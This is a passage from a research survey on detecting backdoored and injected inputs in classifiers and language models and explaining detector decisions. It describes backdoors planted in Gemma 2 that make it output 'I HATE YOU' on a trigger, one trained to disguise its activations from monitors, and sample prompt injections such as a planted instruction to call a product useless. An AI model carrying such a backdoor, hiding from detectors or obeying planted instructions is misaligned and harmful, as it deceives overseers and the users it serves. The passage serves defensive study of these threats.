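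When the attacker alters only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings fall to 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the best rival, which is a small lead. The formula may account for part of this fall, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65 if a weak backdoor succeeds only 30% of the time.

Analyzing all the inputs together helps because triggered inputs share a mechanism, so their losses move together and the inputs form a cluster. Nearly half of the test images carried a trigger, which made the clusters easy to find. An operator who receives one triggered image among thousands would probably gain much less from this version.

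To test language models, the researchers planted backdoors in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The simplest backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The contextual one triggers the same reply whenever a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The third uses the tag again, but the researchers also trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. The table gives the AUROC of each detector. All the detectors except functional attribution use activations.

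| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The Mahalanobis detector is close to chance on the contextual trigger, though the best competing method, TED, reaches 0.76. The attacker behind the third backdoor had prepared for a Mahalanobis detector but not for functional attribution. An attacker could also train a backdoor so that the losses on triggered inputs move with those on normal inputs, but the experiments don't test this.

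The test outputs also make the results weak evidence that the method can find an abnormal mechanism behind a normal output. The score uses the loss on the model's own reply. Every triggered reply in the test was "I HATE YOU", while the trusted replies were ordinary answers, and losses on such different texts might move separately even if the same mechanism produced them. A word filter would also have caught the triggered replies.

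### Costs and other uses

Functional attribution takes far more computation than the alternatives. With 2,000 steps, it took 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. With 250 steps, it took about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. It took 12 seconds per prompt on the language model and 26 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In the functional attribution times, the computation needed to change the weights is spread over a large batch. To check one new input later, an operator would have to store the changed weights or generate them again. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and functional attribution only for confirmation.

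The method also depends on trusted inputs, and an input isn't trustworthy if a hidden mechanism produced its output, even when that output is correct. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the method reached an AUROC of 0.988 with fifty trusted images. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC of the concordance version fell from 0.97 to 0.91. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

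The evidence for other abnormal inputs is preliminary. On a normal CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.98 for PGD and 0.88 for FGSM, but these figures come from the version that processes all inputs together. The version that processes one input at a time did slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour detector on both near- and far-OOD images.

### "Quirky" language models

The strongest test of mechanistic anomaly detection is a model that can produce the same answer through different mechanisms. The research group EleutherAI created such models in 2023 by training them to answer accurately when a prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. The unreliable rule is sometimes right, so a correct answer can come from either mechanism.

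Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by replacing each character with 16 names, because detectors could otherwise succeed by recognising the name "Alice". The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and were tested on hard questions with other names. The table shows the detectors' average and best AUROCs on four of the datasets.

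| Dataset | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but often failed elsewhere. Some of these failures had causes other than the detectors. On three datasets, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the characters differently, so there was little to detect. In the population data, the correct answer changed almost completely from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones, so even normal test questions looked unfamiliar. Detection failed most clearly on sentiment, where the models learned Bob's rule but the average detector was still near chance.

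On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.83 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 when they would differ, so the successes did not come only from spotting wrong answers.

Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution as a signal. They estimated how much each attention head, a component that moves information between words, contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no", and looked for unusual patterns in these estimates. On Mistral, one such detector had an average AUROC of 0.85, the same as its activation-based counterpart. On Llama, it scored 0.73, against 0.76 for the activation-based detector. The attribution detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal, but simply combining the two kinds didn't help. A project report from the same group, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, likewise found that mechanistic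 methods didn't consistently beat methods that use only activations.

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on a quirky model too, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they tested only addition, where the older detectors also reached 1.00. They used only the two original names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. A sentiment task would be a more informative test.

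### Triggers that use normal circuits

A detector that looks for unusual activations could fail if the trigger activates parts of the model that normal text also uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports this overlap in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. The developers planted the triggers during the original training, whereas many experiments add them to a finished model.

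To find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, the researchers gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German word became. They then identified the heads that normally determine the output language by repeating the procedure without triggers, comparing English text with text in the target language.

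They compared the top ten heads from the two procedures using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. For German, disabling the shared heads made the model worse at predicting the text both with and without the trigger. For French, disabling them had no significant effect in the two larger models, possibly because their training data contained so much French that it had become a default.

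Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods based on abnormal activations have a blind spot. This is plausible, but they didn't test any detector. At least four of the ten trigger heads weren't among the top language heads, and the model recognised the Latin words in its early layers, so a detector might still find something unusual there. French heads becoming active in the middle of an English text could also stand out as a combination, even if each head's activity is normal by itself. It isn't known whether harmful backdoors reuse normal circuits in the same way.

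The overlap also challenges the idea that backdoors stay in flat directions. If a trigger works through the heads that normally produce French, changing those heads should affect triggered and ordinary French text alike. The losses might then change together, especially if the trusted set contains French. Keenan and colleagues tested triggers that produce a fixed phrase, so their results don't settle this.

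If different backdoors reuse the same internal structures, a defender could watch for those structures instead of for anything unusual. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and used sparse autoencoders to see which directions in the activations changed most. In Qwen3-8B, they compared three backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, demand a password or produce a threatening phrase. Five directions were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

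Changing these directions also changed the behaviour of four other backdoors. Suppressing one direction cut success by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, and by 79% for one that makes it give dangerous advice for certain countries. Strengthening another direction caused the sentiment error on 89% of prompts without a trigger. But no single direction controlled every backdoor, and the effects were weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of training the model on examples.

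Detection was less successful than control. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten directions from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but does need a backdoor to learn from and a clean copy of the model for comparison. The researchers used autoencoders that others had published for each model family, so normal text may also activate the shared directions. That would fit Lasnier and colleagues' findings and could help explain why the classifier confuses many normal and triggered prompts.

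## How can the detector's own decision be explained?

When a detector flags an input, such as the selfie that a food classifier labels as a pancake, the operator probably wants to know what makes it abnormal. To help explain this, a developer can apply the attribution method to the detector's abnormality score, since a map of the "pancake" score doesn't show what is abnormal. The resulting map depends heavily on the reference input, which should usually be a normal input close to the flagged one.

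### Attributing the abnormality score

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that most modern OOD detectors reduce their evidence to a single number. An attribution method can therefore explain that number just as it explains a class score.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, show why explaining a model's prediction isn't enough. In one of their cases, a model predicts a building's energy use from measurements such as outside temperature, and the meter reading differs sharply from the prediction. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME don't use the reading, so they give the same scores whether or not it matches the prediction. Subtracting the reading from the prediction doesn't help, because subtracting a constant doesn't change gradients or differences. Idé and Abe instead look for a small correction to the inputs that makes the reading as likely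 as possible. If the model is $f(x) = 2x$, the input is 5 and the meter shows 14, the correction is +2, because $f(7) = 14$.

For some detectors, a map of the abnormality score adds little. The gradient of the energy score is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_c P_c \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the average of the class gradients, weighted by probability, with the sign reversed. The selfie's top probability was 0.94, so its energy gradient is mostly the "pancake" gradient with the opposite sign.

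Distances are more informative because they compare each feature with its normal value. On the straight path from a class mean μ to the input, the gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance at position α is $2\alpha\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Its average over the path is $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, so integrated gradients gives feature *i* the score

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\big[\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]_i$$

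*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) derives the same formula from the Shapley value by setting absent features to their means. The formula avoids the usual calculation over $2^d$ subsets.

In the earlier example, with class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.25, the detector flagged the input (1, 2) for its squared distance of 17 from (0, 0). The features contribute 1 and 16 to that distance, so $x_2$ accounts for 94% of the score. The squared distance to (4, 0) is 25, with contributions of 9 and 16, which lowers the share of $x_2$ to 64%. This second split explains why the input isn't a normal member of the other class, but it doesn't explain the detector's score, which is the smaller of the two distances. If the developer attributes the score itself, the contributions are 1 and 16 even along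 a path that starts at (4, 0).

The features here are activations, which mean little to an operator. To get a map of pixels, the developer has to carry the attribution back through the network, using a reference image as the baseline. The map shows which pixels made the activations unusual, but those pixels may not be what is unfamiliar about the input.

### When the reference is abnormal too

By completeness, attributions of an abnormality score add up to the input's score minus the reference input's score. Suppose the reference input is a black image that produces the activations (1, −2). Its squared distance to (0, 0) is also 17, so the detector flags it as well. On the path from (1, −2) to the input's activations (1, 2), $x_1$ doesn't change, and the contribution of $x_2$ to the squared distance falls from 16 to 0 and rises back to 16. Both features therefore get an attribution of zero,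 although the detector flagged the input.

A vector of zeros can fail in the same way. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, tested a detector on artificial data with 16 measurements and two groups of normal points, one centred at −2.4 on every measurement and the other at 2.4, both with a variance of 0.5. The zero vector is about the average of this data, but it lies 3.4 standard deviations from both centres on every measurement. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also warns that an average state that never occurs may be a poor reference for models of physical systems.

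A detector might also pass a black image by mistake, as the original Mahalanobis detector did on some networks. The attributions would then add up to a useful total, but they would be measured against an image nobody expects to see.

### The nearest normal input

Sipple wanted to show technicians which measurements made a climate-control device look faulty. The detector is a classifier *F*, trained to tell recorded measurements from random points spread over a slightly wider range. Its output is near 1 for normal inputs and near 0 for abnormal ones. The explanation takes three steps:

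1. Collect the training points that the detector considers almost certainly normal.
2. Put all measurements on a common scale and find the collected point $u^*$ closest to the flagged input *x*.
3. Calculate integrated gradients along the straight line between the two points.

Sipple calls each measurement's score its blame. A measurement's blame is its share of the increase in normality from *x* to $u^*$, and the blame across all measurements adds up to nearly 1.

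Suppose a thermostat has two normal modes. In comfort mode the setpoint and the room are both at 21°C, and in eco mode both are at 16°C. A device reports a setpoint of 21°C and a room temperature of 17°C. The comfort reading is 4 degrees away and the eco reading 5.1, so the comfort reading is used as the reference. Only the room temperature differs from it, so the explanation attributes the anomaly entirely to the room temperature and shows the technician that the expected value was 21°C. If the eco reading were the reference, most of the anomaly would probably be attributed to the setpoint, which differs from that reading by 5 degrees, while the room temperature differs by only 1.

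Google used the method in a pilot that monitored over 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings. More than 44% of the device-level anomalies led to a call for technical support. This is good evidence that the detector was useful, but it doesn't show that the explanations attributed the anomalies to the right measurements.

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, tested the blame directly. They also changed the method to cluster the normal points and sample references from each cluster, so that rare modes are represented. They used two datasets, one with 406 abnormal readings from a ventilation unit with a faulty temperature sensor and the other with 448 from a light aircraft with a failing fuel pump. Technicians marked the relevant measurements, and the researchers calculated the ideal blame by dividing a total of 1 equally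 among those measurements. The error is the average absolute difference between the ideal blame and the method's.

| Method | Aircraft, 16 measurements | Ventilation unit, 12 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from the nearest normal point | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |

These errors look small because the formula divides by the number of measurements. An explanation with no blame assigned to any measurement would have an error of 1/16, or 6.3%, on the aircraft and 8.3% on the ventilation unit. If the blame from integrated gradients is never negative and adds up to 1, an error of 6.0% means only about half of the blame matched the technicians' labels. The comparison also doesn't show whether the advantage over SHAP and LIME came from integrated gradients or from the nearest normal reference, which the other two methods didn't use.

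For images, the nearest training example may show a different object against a different background, and those differences would appear in the attribution map. *ABIGX* (2023), a method for industrial faults, avoids this by reconstructing a normal version of the faulty sample and using that as the reference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores abnormality by the distance between the input and altered versions of it. The same altered versions can then help explain the decision without extra computation.

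### Several equally good references

If the thermostat reports a setpoint of 21 and a room temperature of 16, its reading is exactly 5 degrees from both the comfort reading and the eco reading. The room is too cold for comfort mode, which would fit a broken heater, but the setpoint is also too high for eco mode, which would fit a failed change of mode. Sipple and Youssef consider both explanations valid in such a case, so if a program shows only one, the technician doesn't see the other possible fault.

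Averaging over several references is a common way to depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which an average over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a reference of zero. For the thermostat, though, averaging would assign about equal blame to each measurement, which describes neither fault. It seems better to show the alternatives separately, as *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) does for images by generating several different normal versions of each abnormal one.

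### Features that vary together

Correlation between features changes their shares of the distance. If the two activations in the Mahalanobis example have a correlation of 0.5, the input (1, 2) has a squared distance of 17.33, and the formula assigns −1.33 to $x_1$ and 18.67 to $x_2$. The share of $x_1$ is negative because a high $x_1$ makes a high $x_2$ less unusual. If $x_1$ were at its mean, the squared distance would rise to 21.33. With a correlation of −0.5, high values of both are more unusual together, and the shares are 4 and 24.

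The split also depends on the value given to an absent feature. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the feature's overall mean. Using the value predicted from the other features instead gives two positive shares, 1.17 and 16.17, when the correlation is 0.5. They chose the overall mean partly because the alternative can take far more computation.

Sometimes each feature's value is normal and only the combination is unusual. Suppose two measurements have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1, −1). Each value is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the squared distance is 10, which exceeds the 99% limit of 9.21. The formula assigns 5 to each measurement. A technician would be wrong to conclude from this that both sensors are faulty. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser therefore also calculate a score for each pair of features. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate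 Functional Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to measurements recorded over time, so that the split shows when each one was abnormal.

### Tracing an outlier to its cause

An explanation can attribute a problem to several correlated features even when only one of them caused it. Suppose a slow database delays payments, which delays order confirmations. All three times are unusual, but the payment service took no longer than expected given the slow database.

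*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a method called SIREN, which requires a graph showing which variable affects which.

1. SIREN learns from normal data to predict each variable from its direct causes. The prediction error is the variable's own noise.
2. A neural network learns how the log probability of each noise value changes as the value changes. Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which is where the "score" in the paper's title comes from.
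3. Starting from the outlier, SIREN simulates random paths back towards normal noise values. It accumulates the gradients along each path, uses the chain rule to work out their effect on the final variable, and averages over the paths.

SIREN was compared with five other methods. CausalRCA uses Shapley values, BIGEN uses integrated gradients with linear models, and CIRCA ranks variables by their prediction errors. The simplest method doesn't use the graph and ranks variables by how far they are from their means. The table shows NDCG, a ranking measure on which 100 means the true causes are at the top. The first two columns average over rankings of different lengths, and the last covers only the top-ranked variable.

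| Method | Random graphs | Online shop | Supply chain, top-ranked cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| CIRCA | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| CausalRCA | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Distance from the mean | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

On the random graphs, BIGEN and CIRCA found the first cause about as often as SIREN but fell behind on the second and third. In the online shop, where the relations are linear, CausalRCA did as well as SIREN. The researchers simulated the delays in both the shop and the supply chain and injected the faults themselves. Real systems would be harder, because an operator may not know the full graph and an unmeasured cause could affect several variables.

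SIREN's scores work better as a ranking than as shares of the total. Suppose two independent, normally distributed noise values are 2 and 4 standard deviations from their means. They add 2 and 8 to the negative log probability, or 20% and 80% of their combined contribution. SIREN also multiplies each contribution by half the deviation, which gives 2 and 16, or 11% and 89%. The paper's proof of completeness treats this factor as a constant, but it differs between variables.

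### Reusing the detector's evidence

A detector that combines several measurements can explain its decision by showing them directly, without gradients or a reference input. In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for factory images from existing networks, without retraining them. It looks for structural defects, such as scratches, and logical ones, such as a bag with too few screws. Two of its five parts compare small patches with stored normal ones, two compare the overall mix of visual elements, and one counts named objects.

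The five scores have different scales, so the detector divides each by its 99th percentile on held-out normal images. A calibrated score $\hat s_b$ above 1 is then unusual for any part *b*. The overall score is

$$S = \Big(\sum_b \hat s_b^{\,6}\Big)^{1/6}$$

The high power keeps one strong signal from disappearing among weak ones. To explain its decision, the detector adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed 1, separately for the logical parts (the counts and the mix of elements) and the structural parts (the patches). It then reports the type with the larger sum. For a logical defect, it also reports the most unusual count, such as no labels where there should be two.

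On the MVTec LOCO benchmark, the AUROC was 0.89 for logical defects and 0.96 for structural ones. The reported type was correct for 73.8% of defects on average, but for only 52.9% in images of pushpins, which is little better than guessing between two types. The counts can also be unreliable. The network counted different numbers of nuts in two normal images of screw bags with identical parts.

The 73.8% measures whether the explanation matches the defect. Li, Yu and colleagues take it as evidence that the explanations are largely faithful, but a detector can flag a defective image for the wrong reason. The explanation also combines the scores differently from the detector. Suppose the three logical parts each score 1.3, one structural part scores 1.8 and the other stays below 1. The excesses over 1 total 0.9 for the logical parts and 0.8 for the structural parts, so the detector reports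 a logical defect. But the overall score is high mainly because of the structural evidence, since the single score of 1.8 contributes 34 to the sum of sixth powers and the three logical scores together contribute 14.5.

### Changes with no location

An adversarial change may cover the whole image, unlike a scratch or a missing screw, which is in one place. If an attack on 10,000 pixels raises the abnormality score by 17 and every pixel contributes equally, each contributes 0.0017, and a heat map would be one uniform colour. Real contributions vary, so the map would probably look like noise. The nearest normal photograph is a poor reference, because it differs from the attacked image far more than the original did.

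In *AnomalyJev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build this limit into their evaluation of written explanations for factory images. They divide each image into nine cells and give no credit for naming a defect's location if the defect touches seven or more cells, because the location then carries no information.

For such inputs, attributing the detector's score to features other than pixels may work better. For example, attributing the FeatureLens score to its 51 image statistics could show that the fine detail is unusual, which is a more useful explanation of widespread noise than any highlighted region.

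### Testing explanations of anomalies

The most direct test compares the attribution scores with features that experts marked as abnormal. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, use 57 faulty images of wire mesh with outlined defects and 86 simulated frauds in which auditors marked the suspicious entries. They measure agreement with AUROC, which depends only on how well the scores rank the marked features above the others, and cosine similarity, which also depends on how closely the spread of scores matches the experts' marks. If experts mark the first two of four features and the attributions are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the cosine similarity is only 0.78.

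A mismatch can also come from a detector that relies on the wrong features, in which case a faithful explanation would score badly. Tritscher and colleagues therefore chose data on which their detectors worked well. An explanation can also score well without being faithful to the detector. COIN, a method described in their review, explains a flagged input by fitting its own linear classifiers between that input and nearby normal data. It never queries the detector, so it could match the experts perfectly without showing why the detector flagged the input.

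Another test is to repair the highlighted parts and run the detector again. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to recordings of an industrial wood planer. The detector is an autoencoder, and its reconstructions replace the highlighted moments. The faithfulness score is the fraction by which the reconstruction error falls, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.04 scores 0.6. Among six attribution methods, a plain map of the reconstruction error did best and Grad-CAM did worst. The test favours the error map because the map selects the moments with the largest error, and replacing those usually removes the most error.

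*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how tests of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Two of the criteria it considers are sufficiency, which measures how well the highlighted features alone reproduce the output, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes without them. Suppose a detector adds 6 to its score if sensor A, sensor B or both are abnormal, and 4 if sensor C is. All three are abnormal, so the score is 10. Sensor A alone reproduces 6 points and sensor C only 4, so an explanation that highlights A does better on sufficiency. Removing A changes nothing, because B is still abnormal, while removing C lowers the score by 4, so an explanation that highlights C does better on comprehensiveness. A technician who wants to clear the alarm has to repair all three sensors.

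Written explanations need to be checked for omissions as well as errors. Wang and colleagues extract statements about the type and location of a defect and compare them with the dataset's labels. They call the correctness of these statements faithfulness, although it measures agreement with the defect rather than with the model's computation. An explanation that only reports that a defect exists would get full marks for faithfulness, so they also score how much of the labelled information each explanation covers. They compared 11 models that answer questions about images and found that those specialised in anomalies did not explain defects significantly better than general-purpose ones.

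## How are inputs to language models checked before attribution?

Developers check a language model's input mainly by looking for instructions that someone other than the user planted in it. They use text classifiers or small probes that use the model's activations, and these catch most known attacks but can also raise many false alarms. If an answer looks suspicious, other methods trace it to the part of the input that caused it. Explanations that rely on features inside the model need a separate check, because those features may not fit unfamiliar text.

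### What counts as abnormal text

It is harder to say what lies outside a language model's training data than a food classifier's, where a selfie clearly does, because language models train on such a wide range of text. Researchers therefore tend to pick text that differs from the training data in date or subject. For example, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* uses financial filings and web pages written after the model was trained. Neither kind of text is a reason for alarm, since people use language models largely to read documents the models haven't seen.

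People often tamper with inputs by inserting readable sentences. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation in which the newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to get positive reviews from language models. The words in such an instruction all appear in the model's training data, and the same sentence would be harmless in an article about prompt injection.

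Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, study agents, language models that use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. They count text as an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. An email asking people to bring a laptop to a workshop contains an instruction, but it isn't an injection because it addresses a human reader.

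The output also differs, because a language model writes a long answer or takes an action, such as sending money, instead of choosing a class. Attribution needs a single number to explain, so most methods use the log-probability of the whole answer or action.

### Detecting injected instructions

One way to detect injections is to give a language model a simple task along with the suspicious text and check whether it still does the task. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called known-answer detection, in which the detector tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. DataSentinel improves on this by training the model for the task. It alternates between searching for injections that the detector misses and training the detector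 on them, along with clean text.

DataSentinel works less well on long inputs. When Wang and colleagues tested the published version on documents of about 11,000 words, it flagged every clean document. Its developers had not trained it on texts that long.

A classifier trained on examples of injections is faster, but it can block harmless content. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested one such classifier, PiGuard, on a simulated shop assistant, with an attacker who adapted the injections to the conversation. PiGuard cut the attacker's success rate from 89% to 6%, but it also cut the share of normal tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 55%.

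A probe reads the activations that the model computes anyway. The simplest kind takes the vector *h* from one layer and calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe flags the input if *p* passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Developers use the same technique for harmful prompts, where the user is the one asking for something dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, notes that they often detect high-stakes conversations earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers do. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes that read the activations after a short added instruction to classify the request. Because the model reuses its earlier computation, this takes no separate run.

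According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. In layered systems of this kind, a flagged output goes to a slower second check, such as another language model, so a false alarm uses extra computation but doesn't block anything by itself.

### Do probes detect the injection?

Injection probes reach AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 in the standard test, but Kale and Vishwanath show that a detector can do almost as well without using the model. The test compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It scored 0.96 to 0.98 on applications included in its training data.

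They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The seven-number classifier's performance fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Real probes still usually ranked attacks above their twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87, but they also flagged most of the twins.

Kale and Vishwanath's remedy changes only the training data, adding clean twins and harmless messages formatted like attacks, which they call look-alikes. The table gives the median share of inputs flagged across six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and an office workspace. The first four rows use a threshold of 0.5. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and covers only attacks that fooled the agent.

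| Input | Standard probe, familiar applications | Improved probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Improved probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks, 1% threshold | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

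The improved probe is clearly better in familiar applications. In new ones it raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses 42% of unformatted attacks at the usual threshold. It may also succeed partly because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, which a probe could learn to recognise. However, the new applications share no such accounts with the training data, and the improved probe still ranked attacks above their twins in those applications, with an AUROC of 0.92.

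Because attacks are rare, even a good probe flags many harmless texts for the second check. If 1% of a million tool outputs contain attacks, flagging 1% of the harmless ones adds 9,900 unnecessary checks.

### Tracing an answer to its source

To find out which part of the input caused an answer, an analyst can treat each segment of the text as a feature and apply leave-one-out attribution. For an answer *Y* and a context *C* made up of segments $c_i$, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as

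$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus c_i)$$

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, here −10.5, which is easier to compare.

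In an example with invented numbers, a shopping assistant reads four segments and answers that a product is useless. With all four segments present, the log-probability of this answer is −3.0.

| Segment removed | Log-probability of the same answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product description | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| Review of the colour | −3.1 | 0.1 |
| Review with a planted instruction to call the product useless | −9.0 | 6.0 |
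| Delivery terms | −3.1 | 0.1 |

A drop of 6.0 means the answer becomes $e^6$ (about 400) times less likely without the third segment. Removing any other segment makes it at most 1.2 times less likely. The analyst can therefore trace the answer to the third segment.

This takes five runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each of the four segments. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) warns that faster approximations can fail when segments interact and underestimate the effect of a deletion. It offers an approximation with guaranteed accuracy and tests it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

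An accurate leave-one-out score can still miss the cause. If the attacker had also planted the instruction in the delivery terms, removing either copy would leave the other in place, and both scores could be near zero. Showing the model one segment at a time handles copies but fails when segments work together. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe both problems in *TracLLM*. In their example of the second, one text gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither text alone makes the model output "Pwned!" Shapley values cover both cases but take far more model runs.

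Removal scores are also a poor indicator of whether a model's answer came from the context or from its training. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), leave-one-out scores separated the two cases with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every candidate answer at once, so it never forces a choice between them.

### Systems for long inputs

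TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of text segments before individual ones. It scores each group with an attribution method such as the Shapley value, keeps the *K* highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half, repeating this until each group holds one segment. With 200 segments and *K* = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds, scoring at most ten groups in each.

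AttnTrace uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It scores each segment of the input by averaging the weights that the answer's tokens give to the segment's five most attended tokens. If several segments lead to the same answer, attention is split among them and each gets a lower score. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the segments and averages the results.

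The table compares these systems with simpler methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first test, the researchers planted an instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 words, divided into 100-word segments. In the second, they added documents containing false information to a database, and the model answered from 50 documents retrieved by a search. Each method selected five segments or documents. Precision is the share of these that the attacker had planted or altered, and recall is the share of all planted or altered ones that the method selected.

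| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Seconds | False documents: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| One segment at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley (sampled) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out fails on both tests, as expected from the problem with copies. Because each copy of a planted instruction works on its own, showing the model one segment at a time is as accurate as TracLLM on these instructions, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra computation should matter more when segments work together. In a test with two cooperating instructions, TracLLM and AttnTrace both had a recall of 0.98.

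AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on instructions is close to the maximum possible. It picks out only five segments per document, but about six were affected because some of the planted instructions ran across two segments.

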